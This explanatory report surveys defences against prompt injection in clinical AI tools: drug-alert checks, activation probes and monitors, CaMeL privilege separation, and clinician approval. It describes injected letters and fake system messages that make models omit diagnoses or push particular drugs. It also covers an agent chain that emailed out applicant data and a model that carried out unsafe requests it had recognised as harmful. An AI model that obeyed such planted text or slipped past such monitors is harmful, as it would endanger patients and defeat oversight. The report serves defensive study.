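Hospitals already use older software to check orders when a clinician prescribes a drug. It looks up the drug, dose and route in a medication knowledge base and compares them with coded facts about the patient, such as allergies, other medicines, age and pregnancy. If a rule matches, it shows an alert or blocks the order. The software doesn't interpret prose, so a persuasive letter has no direct effect on it.

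Fixed checks could stop some of the worst recommendations in Lee and colleagues' simulated consultations, which included drugs contraindicated in pregnancy and dangerous drug interactions. But the checks need a coded order and a coded patient record, and a public chatbot may have neither.

Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, measured how well such checks work in practice. They used a test in which hospital staff enter fictitious patients and unsafe orders into their own record system and note which orders trigger a warning. The researchers ran one version on Medi-Span, a commercial knowledge base, with every alert switched on, and compared its scores with those of hospitals that used the same product in 2018.

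| Type of check | Unsafe orders caught with all alerts on | Average caught in hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Single dose | 100% | 80.6% |
| Daily dose | 100% | 80.4% |
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Conflict with a diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Unsuitable for an older patient | 100% | 22.0% |
| Overall, including other checks | 94% | 65.7% |

Much of the difference appears to come from how hospitals set up the product. They can switch off types of alert, raise the severity needed to trigger one, or change the dose threshold. Overall scores in 2018 ranged from 24% to 100%, and the record-system vendor explained almost none of the variation. In 2024, scores ranged from 26% to 89% across 16 hospitals in one health system, all using the same record system and knowledge base. A hospital that connects an AI tool to its existing drug checks should therefore test its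 own configuration instead of relying on the vendor's score.

Co and colleagues report that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status accurate in the patient's problem list, so a rule against a drug that harms a fetus may not trigger for a pregnant patient.

The 94% score is also generous, because the test counts unsafe orders that trigger a warning but doesn't penalise unnecessary warnings. This gives an advantage to a product with every alert turned on. Two of the five researchers work for Wolters Kluwer, which makes Medi-Span.

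The checks in the table probably wouldn't catch the missing apixaban, because they examine drugs that someone orders. A hospital could add a rule that prompts the physician for a reason whenever a patient with atrial fibrillation and a previous stroke goes home without a blood thinner. *MDIA* (2026) describes a multi-agent system for medical questions that similarly uses a short table of dangerous combinations, such as loperamide, a diarrhoea drug, in a patient with a fever. If the system's text would recommend a listed combination, the system either refuses to write it or adds a warning. Such rules are predictable, but each covers only the danger its writers anticipated.

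### Alerts that clinicians override

Catching an unsafe order does little good if the clinician dismisses the warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts from one Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of all the alerts and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

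Many of these alerts were probably unnecessary. Only 9.7% involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest involved a related one. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. But Masud and colleagues suspect some prescribers override alerts out of habit, which would explain why the severity of the reaction made so little difference.

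Drug-interaction alerts do little better. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 such alerts in 2020.

Overriding an alert can be appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. In the studies that assessed appropriateness, expert reviewers approved 63% to 100% of overrides for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. The studies used different criteria and covered different alerts, so these ranges don't give a typical rate, but they show that some clinicians dismissed warnings they should have followed.

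A physician may dismiss a guardrail's warning about apixaban without reading it if it appears in the same pop-up window as dozens of irrelevant allergy alerts.

### Models that check orders against the record

Some researchers are trying to reduce unnecessary warnings by having a language model consider the patient as a whole. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,001 invented cases, each with a prescription and a 20-field patient profile. The guardrail must decide whether the prescription is safe for that patient and identify any of 17 types of risk that apply.

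General-purpose guardrail models did badly without further training. One version of Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of unsafe prescriptions but also 80.3% of safe ones, while an older version flagged almost nothing. Removing the patient's profile barely changed the accuracy of models without this training, which suggests they made little use of it.

Khosravi and colleagues then trained models to list the evidence in the profile for each risk before giving a verdict. On drugs absent from its training data, the most accurate model, based on Qwen3-14B, caught 96.0% of unsafe prescriptions and wrongly flagged 7.2% of safe ones. But about half of the benchmark's prescriptions are unsafe. In a hospital where only 1% were unsafe, about seven in eight of the model's warnings would be false if the error rates stayed the same. The benchmark also treats the profile as true, so it has the same gap as the check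 by Sakib and colleagues.

Fixed rules and language models can also work together, because they make different mistakes. For *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took correct records of an agent's work in a simulated health record and added one clinical error to each copy, producing 416 faulty versions. The errors included wrong patients, tenfold dose changes and skipped laboratory tests. A prompt injection could cause similar errors, although none of these came from one.

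A rule-based checker with access to the full record caught 71% of the errors, a majority vote of six language-model judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The rules caught every skipped laboratory test but none of the wrong codes for drugs, tests or referrals. The judges caught all the wrong codes but only 35% of the cases in which the agent misreported a clinical value. In some of these cases, a judge identified that the value contradicted the record but still rated the agent's work safe.

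The judges also needed to see the record. When they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 54% to 56% of correct cases and could not tell them from faulty ones. When they also saw the record system's responses, they flagged 6% to 8% of correct cases. Adding more judges helped little because the judges, like the agents in MDAgents, tended to make the same mistakes.

The study can't show how many false alarms the combination would cause. All the correct cases Ghafouri used had already passed the rule-based checker, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them. Ghafouri estimates that if 1% of an agent's tasks contained an error, only a quarter of the best single judge's warnings would be right.

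## Reading the model's internal state for signs of injection

A discharge summary that omits apixaban can still read well, so software that checks only the summary may miss the error. A monitor can also look for signs of manipulation inside the model. A language model processes text in successive stages called layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, each list contains 5,376 numbers.

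A planted sentence can change the model's answer only by changing the model's activations, so a successful injection alters them even when the answer looks ordinary. These changes are hard to recognise because harmless changes to the input also alter the activations.

### A classifier trained on activations

The cheaper approach is to train a small classifier on activations, like the probe that Ye and colleagues used to study role markers. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, started with 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 texts into which they had inserted an instruction. They ran each one through a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and recorded the activations of the last token, which draw on all the text before it. They then fitted a linear classifier for each layer and kept the layer that best separated the two groups on texts held back from training. The classifier computes:

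p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. If p is above 0.5, PIShield flags the text.

On average, PIShield wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless texts across six public datasets and missed 1.4% of injections across eight. It took 0.033 seconds per text, compared with 0.753 seconds for DataSentinel, because the model only reads the text without writing an answer. Zou and colleagues simulated an attacker with full access to the model and the classifier, who adjusted the injections to escape detection. PIShield missed at most 2% of these on each of four datasets.

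The harmless datasets contained general questions, reading passages and stories, not clinical records. In the long documents, the researchers inserted each malicious instruction three times, which probably made it easier to detect. PIShield also relies on the difference between text with and without instructions. Zou and colleagues warn that it may flag legitimate instructions, which are common in referral letters. The persuasive paragraph about apixaban contains no instruction, so PIShield would probably miss it.

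### Failed and successful attacks

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted PIShield and four other methods to two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. For each model, they compared 2,000 attacks with 1,000 harmless texts and separated the attacks that changed the model's response from those that failed. The table shows their results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text (0.5 is chance).

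| Method and model | Failed attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield, Qwen | 0.898 | 0.637 |
| PIShield, Gemma | 0.980 | 0.821 |
| Attention Tracker, Qwen | 0.691 | 0.949 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma | 0.636 | 0.887 |

PIShield was better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection produces a strong internal signal but is easy for the model to reject, whereas a subtler one may produce a weaker signal and have more influence. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, did better on successful attacks. But it is not a ready replacement, because it flagged at least 98% of harmless long documents in Zou and colleagues' tests.

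The comparison covers only two models and one prompt format, and adapting PIShield may have weakened it. Still, a hospital could reasonably ask a vendor for the detection rate on successful attacks alone, since those are most likely to affect a patient.

### False alarms on harmless instructions

A classifier can also score well in tests by learning something other than the injection. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained probes on AgentDojo conversations with six open models. They also built a baseline from seven simple figures, such as the length of the latest tool result and the number of messages so far. This baseline used no activations, but it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard test. AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make tool results longer, so position and length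 were enough to detect them.

The researchers then tested the probes at the same moments in conversations without an injection. Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases. They also flagged 90% of harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Adding closely matched harmless examples to the training data reduced these rates to 17% and 33%. With a stricter threshold, the improved probes caught a median of 95% of successful attacks in applications they had trained on and 82% in new ones.

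A probe that flags a third of harmless instructions would still raise many false alarms on referral letters. A hospital would probably need to train such a probe on its own letters, with and without injections, before using it.

Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool results in many of its products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. Averaging over a long document can dilute the signal from a short harmful passage, and the same can happen with a paragraph planted in a long patient record. To address this, one of their designs uses only the highest-scoring tokens.

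Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model that checked only the uncertain cases. The combination used the language model for 8% of requests and made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. With a similar arrangement in a hospital, most letters might not need the slower check.

### Turning activations into text

A classifier gives a score for the one property it was trained to detect. A natural-language autoencoder instead turns activations into text that a person can read. An Anthropic team describes the method in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two language models. The verbaliser receives the activations for one token and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to recover the original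 numbers. Training adjusts both models to reduce the error:

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original list of activations, V(h) is the description and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. The formula rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, but it doesn't require them to be true or even readable, so the team first trained the verbaliser to imitate summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's model.

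### Hidden instructions in discharge letters and scans

In *What the model knows but does not say* (November 2026), Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues tested this method as a monitor for clinical models. They had Gemma-3-27B read a discharge letter or medical image and answer a question. Software then ran the input and answer through the model again and recorded the activations at layer 41 for each token of the answer. A ready-made verbaliser turned the activations into descriptions.

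Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read the descriptions and the answer separately and judged whether each showed signs of an injection. The judge never received the letter or image, so planted text could not reach it directly. Some of that text might still reach it through the descriptions, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these sometimes quote the input word for word.

In one type of attack, the user asked for a summary of the patient's main conditions, and the injection instructed the model to write a short, reassuring paragraph without diagnoses or medicines. In the other, the user asked for a blood-pressure treatment, and the injection instructed the model to favour nifedipine and aspirin while presenting the choice as neutral clinical judgement.

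Each injection came in two versions, one written to look like a hospital style guide and the other like a system message. The researchers added them to 50 de-identified discharge letters and placed them in faint text below 19 medical images. They also ran every case without an injection as a control. The table shows how many cases the judge flagged.

| Aim and input | Version | Flagged from internal state | Flagged from answer |
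|---|---|---|---|
| Omit conditions, letter | Clean control | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| | Style guide | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| | False system message | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Omit conditions, image | Clean control | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| | Style guide | 18 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| | False system message | 15 of 19 | 6 of 19 |
| Recommend drugs, letter | Clean control | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| | Style guide | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
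| | False system message | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Recommend drugs, image | Clean control | 1 of 19 | 1 of 19 |
| | Style guide | 18 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| | False system message | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 |

The judge caught significantly more attacks from the internal state in all eight comparisons. The difference was greatest when the style guide told the model to omit conditions from a letter. In one such case, the clean answer named a kidney cancer, while the attacked answer offered only general reassurance. The verbaliser's text for the attacked answer included "affirming positive, reassuring language throughout".

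The monitor did worst on the false system message that promoted drugs in letters. All 50 answers recommended nifedipine and read like ordinary advice, but the judge flagged only seven from the internal state. The style-guide version was easier to catch, partly because the model openly cited an "institutional prescribing note" to justify its choice in 30 of 50 answers, including 11 of the 12 that the judge flagged.

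The judge also flagged some cases in which the attack had failed. In images, the false system message led the model to recommend nifedipine in nine of 19 cases, but the judge flagged 15 based on the internal state, so at least six flags were for answers that did not recommend it.

One false alarm in 50 clean control letters is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is about 0.4% to 10%. At the volume of tasks Duke's Scout handles, that could mean about 25 to more than 700 false alarms a month.

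Comparing the internal state only with the answer also favours the new monitor. A judge that can't see the letter has little to flag in a reassuring summary. Ghafouri's judges did better when they could see the record, so a checker with both the letter and the summary might notice the missing diagnoses. Hauke and colleagues also didn't run a text-based detector on the letters, which might have caught the style guide directly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reading the internal state works better than these simpler checks.

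### Physician ratings and a second model

Two physicians, a second-year resident and a board-certified specialist, rated 234 of Gemma's answers without knowing which came from attacked cases. They agreed with each other on 93.6% of the answers and with the judge on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78 between the two physicians, but 0.36 and 0.26 between each physician and the judge. Hauke and colleagues attribute the low values to the small number of flagged answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians reached 0.78 on the same answers.

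The physicians and the automated judge disagreed most about drug recommendations based on images. The physicians flagged an average of 87% of answers for the style guide and 74% for the false system message, while the judge flagged 53% and 21%. The rates from the internal state, 95% and 79%, were not significantly higher than the physicians'. For omitted conditions, however, the physicians flagged almost none of the answers, so the internal state did reveal something a careful reader of the answer would miss. The physicians did not rate the verbaliser's text, so the results for that text depend entirely on the judge.

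Hauke and colleagues repeated the letter experiments on Llama-3.3-70B. For omitted conditions, the judge flagged 49 of 50 style-guide attacks and all 50 false system messages from the internal state, compared with 13 and none from the answer. It also flagged three of 50 clean letters. The drug attacks were much harder to detect. The judge flagged 17 of 50 style-guide attacks. It flagged six of 50 false system messages, the same rate as for clean cases.

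A separate experiment with Gemma suggests that the model can recognise a request as harmful and still carry it out. The team gave it 20 clearly unsafe clinical requests, such as one to fabricate trial data, and 20 harmless questions. Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with six. While Gemma was still reading, the verbaliser's text showed a safety concern for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused and for all six it carried out. None of the harmless questions produced this sign. A monitor could use the sign as an early warning, but it would not show whether the model was about to comply.

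### Whether the descriptions are faithful

A verbaliser is a language model, so its text may reflect the input or its own knowledge more than the activations of the model under study. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods on simple factual questions, such as the currency of a country. Llama 3.1 answered 64% correctly from the original text alone, and a trained verbaliser that used activations also answered 64% correctly. In other tests, verbalisers often supplied facts from their own knowledge that the model under study lacked.

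Natural-language autoencoders, which Li and colleagues did not test, also make mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions these autoencoders produce contain many false claims about the input. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true.

More training doesn't necessarily improve descriptions of a model's internal state. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added unsupported details, which a revised training method reduced. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims, but found that extended training could worsen performance on some auditing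 tests.

There is some evidence that the descriptions reflect what the model is computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude's activations from just before it completed a rhyme with "rabbit" and changed its references from a rabbit to a mouse. They then converted the edited description back into activations and used the difference to alter the model's calculation. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

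An injection monitor can still work if some details in its descriptions are false, as long as the descriptions reliably change when an injection is present. But if the verbaliser mainly repeats the planted text, the monitor is filtering the input with more computation than necessary. Comparing it with a judge that reads the original letter would help show whether this is the case. False details matter more if a clinician reads the descriptions, because the descriptions could mention a diagnosis that appears in neither the letter nor the answer.

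### Running a monitor in a hospital

Only the organisation that runs a model can record its activations. A hospital whose tool uses a closed model therefore depends on the vendor to do the monitoring. PIShield is a partial alternative. The hospital can run a small open model over each incoming letter and classify that model's activations. The classifier can detect that the letter contains an instruction, but not how the instruction affects the hospital's main model.

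Each verbaliser also has to match the model it describes. When Li and colleagues trained a verbaliser from one model family on activations from another, its accuracy on currencies was 0%, compared with 79% within the same family. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that their verbalisers seemed to work on fine-tuned versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully. A hospital that switched to a different model would probably need a new verbaliser. For Gemma-3-27B, the main training stage of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

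Running the monitor also takes a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so a 600-token discharge summary would require about 300,000 tokens of description, which the judge would then have to read. Describing only some of the tokens would take less compute but could miss the relevant part. In one of the Anthropic team's tests, a sample of 50 tokens from a long response often missed suspicions that were explicit in the model's output.

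The judge's instructions also limit what the monitor can find. Hauke and colleagues told the judge to look for false reassurance or omissions, promotion of a product or agenda, and obedience to a concealed instruction. A developer can cover another type of attack by adding a sentence to the instructions, whereas PIShield would need new training examples. Someone still has to anticipate the attack, though, and the persuasive paragraph about apixaban might not fit any of the three descriptions. If the model treats it as a genuine specialist's opinion, the activations may closely resemble those for any letter that recommends a change of treatment.

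Hauke and colleagues did not test persuading injections or attacks designed to evade their monitor. They suggest adding a lightweight numerical classifier to catch the false system messages that the verbaliser missed, but they have not tested the two together.

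## Limiting what the tool can do and requiring a clinician's approval

A hospital's detectors and monitors may miss the forged paragraph about apixaban. The hospital can still limit the damage by restricting what the assistant can access and change, and requiring a clinician to approve its most consequential actions.

### Least privilege in a clinical tool

Least privilege is the security principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Developers often give agents more access than that, sometimes more than their users have. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends that developers never give an agent more access than its user has, and that they reduce the agent's access from there as far as they can.

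The physician in the invented case can probably open thousands of charts, but a discharge summary requires only one. When the physician opens the woman's chart, ordinary software can store her identifier and add it to every search the assistant makes. The model then cannot request another patient's record, so an injected instruction to fetch one fails even if the model follows it.

The assistant should also be read-only by default, because it needs to read notes, results and letters but write only a draft. If none of its tools can change the medication list directly, an injection can at most lead it to propose a change.

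A guardrail that enforces a fixed list of permitted tool calls prevents the assistant from taking other actions, but it doesn't control what the permitted tools do. *Why Trust Your Agent?* points out that if an outside supplier changed how a permitted tool behaved, the list would not reveal it. The hospital would also have to verify the tool's definition.

Where the software assembles the prompt also affects how much of it an attacker can change. If it does so in the user's browser, the user can alter everything the model receives, including the patient's data. If the hospital's server builds the prompt from stored records, the browser supplies only the user's message. Malicious code in the browser could still change that message, as in Lee and colleagues' simulated consultations, but not the rest of the prompt.

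### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Even with these limits, a single model may read an untrusted letter and then choose the next tool call. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting this work between two models. A privileged model plans actions from the user's request and never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools.

The quarantined model's answers could still carry an injection to the privileged model, so developers have to restrict them, for example to a fixed format such as yes or no. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* applies this to a diagnosis chatbot by having the model record the patient's symptoms in a structured form with no free text. The form leaves no room for an injected order, but it also omits any symptom that doesn't fit. A fixed format also can't guarantee that the answer is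 true, because an injection could still make the model enter "Stop apixaban" in a form for medication changes, where it would be a valid entry.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, lets the privileged model handle answers without seeing them. This model writes a short program based only on the user's request and descriptions of the tools. For a discharge summary, the program might look like this:

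```
letters = search_record("outside correspondence")
notes   = search_record("ward notes")
meds    = get_medication_list()
summary = reader("Summarise this admission", letters, notes, meds)
save_draft(summary)
```

Here `reader` is the quarantined model. Separate software, called the interpreter, runs the program and stores each result under its name. The privileged model has already written the program, so nothing in the letter can add a step to it. An order in the letter to email the record to a stranger fails because the program contains no email step.

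The program fixes the control flow, meaning which actions can occur and in what order. An attacker might still alter the data that passes through those actions, such as the address in an email the user requested. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and with who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy and allows or denies the call. A hospital could deny any medication change whose drug name came from an outside letter. But that would also deny changes that outside specialists had recommended, so it would usually make more sense to send all such changes to the physician for approval.

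Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the entire program before it runs. In one of their examples, a security team's agent may disconnect a computer only after a specialist approves. If the program lacks an approval step, their software rejects it, shows the privileged model where the program breaks the rule and prompts it for a corrected version. The same method could require an approval step before any medication change. This check confirms only that the program includes an approval step, so the interpreter would still have to check that someone gave approval.

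CaMeL does not protect the content of the summary. In the program above, the quarantined model reads the forged paragraph and may leave out apixaban. If the physician also asked the assistant to prepare any changes that the letters recommend, the program would include a step for changing medicines, and the forged letter could trigger that step without altering the program.

### What the separation costs

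The privileged model has to plan without seeing the documents, which makes some tasks harder. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured this effect on 112 professional tasks, in which a lead agent divides the work among four specialised agents. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 points. The restriction seems to affect more capable models less, but ward staff would still notice a reduction of this size.

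Part of the difficulty is that the program must process a tool's output before the privileged model has any information about the output's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to fully describe each tool's output format to get reasonable results. A hospital could write such descriptions for laboratory results, but referral letters have no standard format, so the quarantined model would have to handle most of them.

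CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents pass text to each other. In one test with three agents, all using CaMeL, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. An injection in the applicant database correctly reached the lead agent as data. The lead agent's program then pasted the summary into a request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. A hospital would have the same problem if a lead agent summarised the referral letter in a request to a separate medication agent.

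Peters-Gill and colleagues solved this by sending instructions and data separately. Their interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool's output. On a version of the AgentDojo tasks adapted for several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the new method. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although a more determined attacker might have succeeded. On the 112 professional tasks, the new method lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

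### A medical report generator before and after a redesign

Researchers have rarely tested such restrictions in clinical software. The main exception is an experiment that Liam Kearns of the software company AuraQ ran in May and June 2026 and reported in *Why Trust Your Agent?*. Kearns used an application that writes reports on hospital visits. For Covid-19 visits, the application also uses an image classifier called Covid-Net and a library of similar chest X-rays to add a diagnosis and a probability to the report.

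In the original design, one agent had every tool and all the data. The application built its prompts from copies of records held in the user's browser, where the database's access rules no longer applied. It also reused one conversation for all requests, so an injection by one user could retrieve another patient's report.

The redesign splits the work among four agents. A router chooses the agents and tools for each report without seeing patient data. A search agent retrieves the patient's details, an X-ray agent examines the image, and a writing agent produces the report. The server assembles the prompts, and each agent starts fresh with every request. A policy file lists the tools each agent may call, a detector screens the text of the visit, and a final check looks for unauthorised tool calls.

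Kearns ran both designs with five small, inexpensive models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three from OpenAI (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano). Each model wrote 40 ordinary reports and 40 Covid-19 reports about invented patients under each design, for a total of 800 reports. A report counted as accurate if the application called the right tools, completed every mandatory field, invented nothing and represented any Covid-19 results correctly. The redesign raised accuracy from 72.5% to 86.5%. It also added between 5 and 72 seconds to the median time, depending on the model and type of report. It raised the cost by at most 20%, except for GPT-4.1-nano's Covid-19 reports, which cost 51% more.

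For the security test, Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each of three routes and tried each attack once per model. An attack succeeded if the output differed from the attack-free result in the way the attacker intended. The redesign's prompts don't use data from the browser, so Kearns tested that route only on the original. This gave 300 trials of the original design and 200 of the redesign.

| Route | Attack success, original | Attack success, redesign |
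|---|---|---|
| Retrieved content (X-ray records) | 31% | 10% |
| Data fields (notes on the visit) | 42% | 25% |
| Data held in the browser | 59% | Not applicable |

Both reductions are too large to plausibly be due to chance. But the original design was unusually exposed, so a hospital whose tool already builds prompts on the server would probably see a smaller improvement.

### Acting outside the task and corrupting the task

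The results look quite different when grouped by the attacker's goal. The table covers the first two routes, with 200 trials of each design.

| Attacker's goal | Successes, original | Successes, redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis, through retrieved content | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Change the diagnosis, through data fields | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Disclose patient data or hidden instructions | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
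| Misuse a tool | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Replace the report with other text | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 altered the Covid-19 diagnosis or its probability. The other three revealed the system prompt, the list of tools or technical details, but no patient records. Attacks on the diagnosis made up 40% of the trials, so the number Kearns tried doesn't fully explain their share of the successes.

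The redesign withholds the access an injection would need to disclose another patient's record or misuse a tool. An injection could still change the diagnosis, because that requires only the writing agent's ability to state one. Least privilege can't remove that ability without making the tool useless.

Attacks through data fields were probably more persistent because the writing agent reads clinical notes directly and is supposed to use them, while retrieved X-ray records reach it only through the X-ray agent's structured output. Kearns offers this explanation as a hypothesis because the application didn't log how each agent handled the retrieved text. Two attacks written as physicians' notes, each dictating a particular probability, worked on all five models under both designs.

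Both versions of the forged letter in the apixaban case corrupt the assistant's task, since a discharge summary has to include a list of medicines. An injection that sent the woman's record to an outside address would make the assistant act outside its task. Hospitals can largely prevent actions outside the task by limiting the assistant's permissions, but they can't largely prevent corruption of the task that way.

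A hospital also cannot simply stop its tool from reading what clinicians write. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found that this text influences models for both better and worse.

Kearns suggests a partial remedy that nobody has yet tested in this application. Ordinary software could write the Covid-Net probability into the finished report, replacing anything the model wrote there, and flag any sentence that contradicts it. This would work for values that come from a trusted instrument or classifier. No instrument measures whether a patient should continue apixaban, so that decision would still have to be checked against the patient's findings.

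### Why no single control gets the credit

The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had succeeded against the original. In six of them, the log shows that a model attempted a forbidden tool call and the policy file blocked it. The detector accounts for at most six more, because it rejected only two of the 20 data-field attacks before they reached a model. Kearns could not attribute the other 31 to a particular control.

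The results could be due to the server-side prompts, the division of data between agents, the final check (which kept no log) or the models' own behaviour. Kearns introduced all the changes together and did not test the same protections with only one agent. A hospital therefore can't conclude from this experiment that splitting one agent into four would make its tool safer.

Chance may also explain some of the 43, because each attack ran only once per model. Five other attacks failed against the original design but succeeded against the redesign. Kearns scored every result alone, knowing which design had produced it, and grouped the attacks by goal after seeing the results. No attack was adapted to the defences, and larger models might respond differently. Still, 22 attacks on the diagnosis succeeded through data fields and none misused a tool, a difference that is probably too large for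 these weaknesses to explain.

### When to ask for approval, and what to show

A clinician's approval is the main remaining control over attacks that corrupt the task. Goh and colleagues reserve it for high-impact actions. Searching the open chart or saving a draft shouldn't need approval, because a physician who has to confirm every search will soon stop reading the requests.

Some actions that look harmless can be dangerous. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* warns against exempting emails to colleagues from review, because a prompt injection could make the tool ask a colleague to approve something or ignore an alert. In a hospital, an internal message asking the pharmacy to withhold apixaban could do as much harm as a change to the medication list.

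Requiring approval of tool calls would not catch a draft that omits apixaban. To catch the omission, software could compare the draft with the patient's current medication list and prompt the physician to decide about each missing drug. The table shows what the physician might need to see.

| On the approval screen | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| The exact change | Apixaban is on the current list but missing from the draft |
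| Why the patient takes the drug | Atrial fibrillation and a previous stroke |
| The passage behind the change, in its original wording | The paragraph near the end of the referral letter |
| Where the passage came from | An outside clinic, with no matching note from the hospital's cardiologists |
| Findings that might justify the change | None: no bleeding, normal blood count and kidney function |

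The information a physician reviews before approving a change should, as far as possible, be taken directly from the record by ordinary software. If the assistant writes the explanation, a forged letter may already have influenced what the physician reads. Finding the passage behind a change is the hardest part, because the assistant may cite the wrong source. When no source is available, the screen should indicate that there is none.

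### Automation bias and workload

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. It weakens approval as a control because the reviewer may accept the error the review is supposed to catch.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. They asked 225 physicians from 42 countries to make diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised neurocritical care cases with the help of a conversational AI. Each physician used the same model under two conditions, without being told that it had instructions to steer them towards correct options in one and harmful options in the other. Across 2,485 decisions, physicians made harmful choices 2% of the time with the helpful version and 49% of the time with the harmful one, an adjusted difference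 of 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51).

The model in this experiment had harmful instructions throughout the conversation, which is more like an attacker controlling the tool's system prompt than planting a paragraph in a letter. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect physicians to approve half of all injected recommendations. But the result shows that physicians can make harmful decisions in their own field even when the final choice is theirs.

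Training may not be enough to keep clinicians from being misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Physicians given suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free ones.

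Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues argue in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) that time pressure and mental load undermine review by physicians, and that nobody can keep checking every recommendation as the number of recommendations grows. Hospital staff already override most medication alerts, and clinicians could similarly come to approve requests without careful review.

The rarity of attacks adds to the problem. Suppose a physician reviews 20 proposed changes a day, and one in 10,000 comes from an injection. The physician would see an injected change about once every 500 working days, or roughly two years. Nearly every change on the approval screen would be either correct or an ordinary mistake, so the physician would have little reason to suspect an attack.

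### Evidence that review helps

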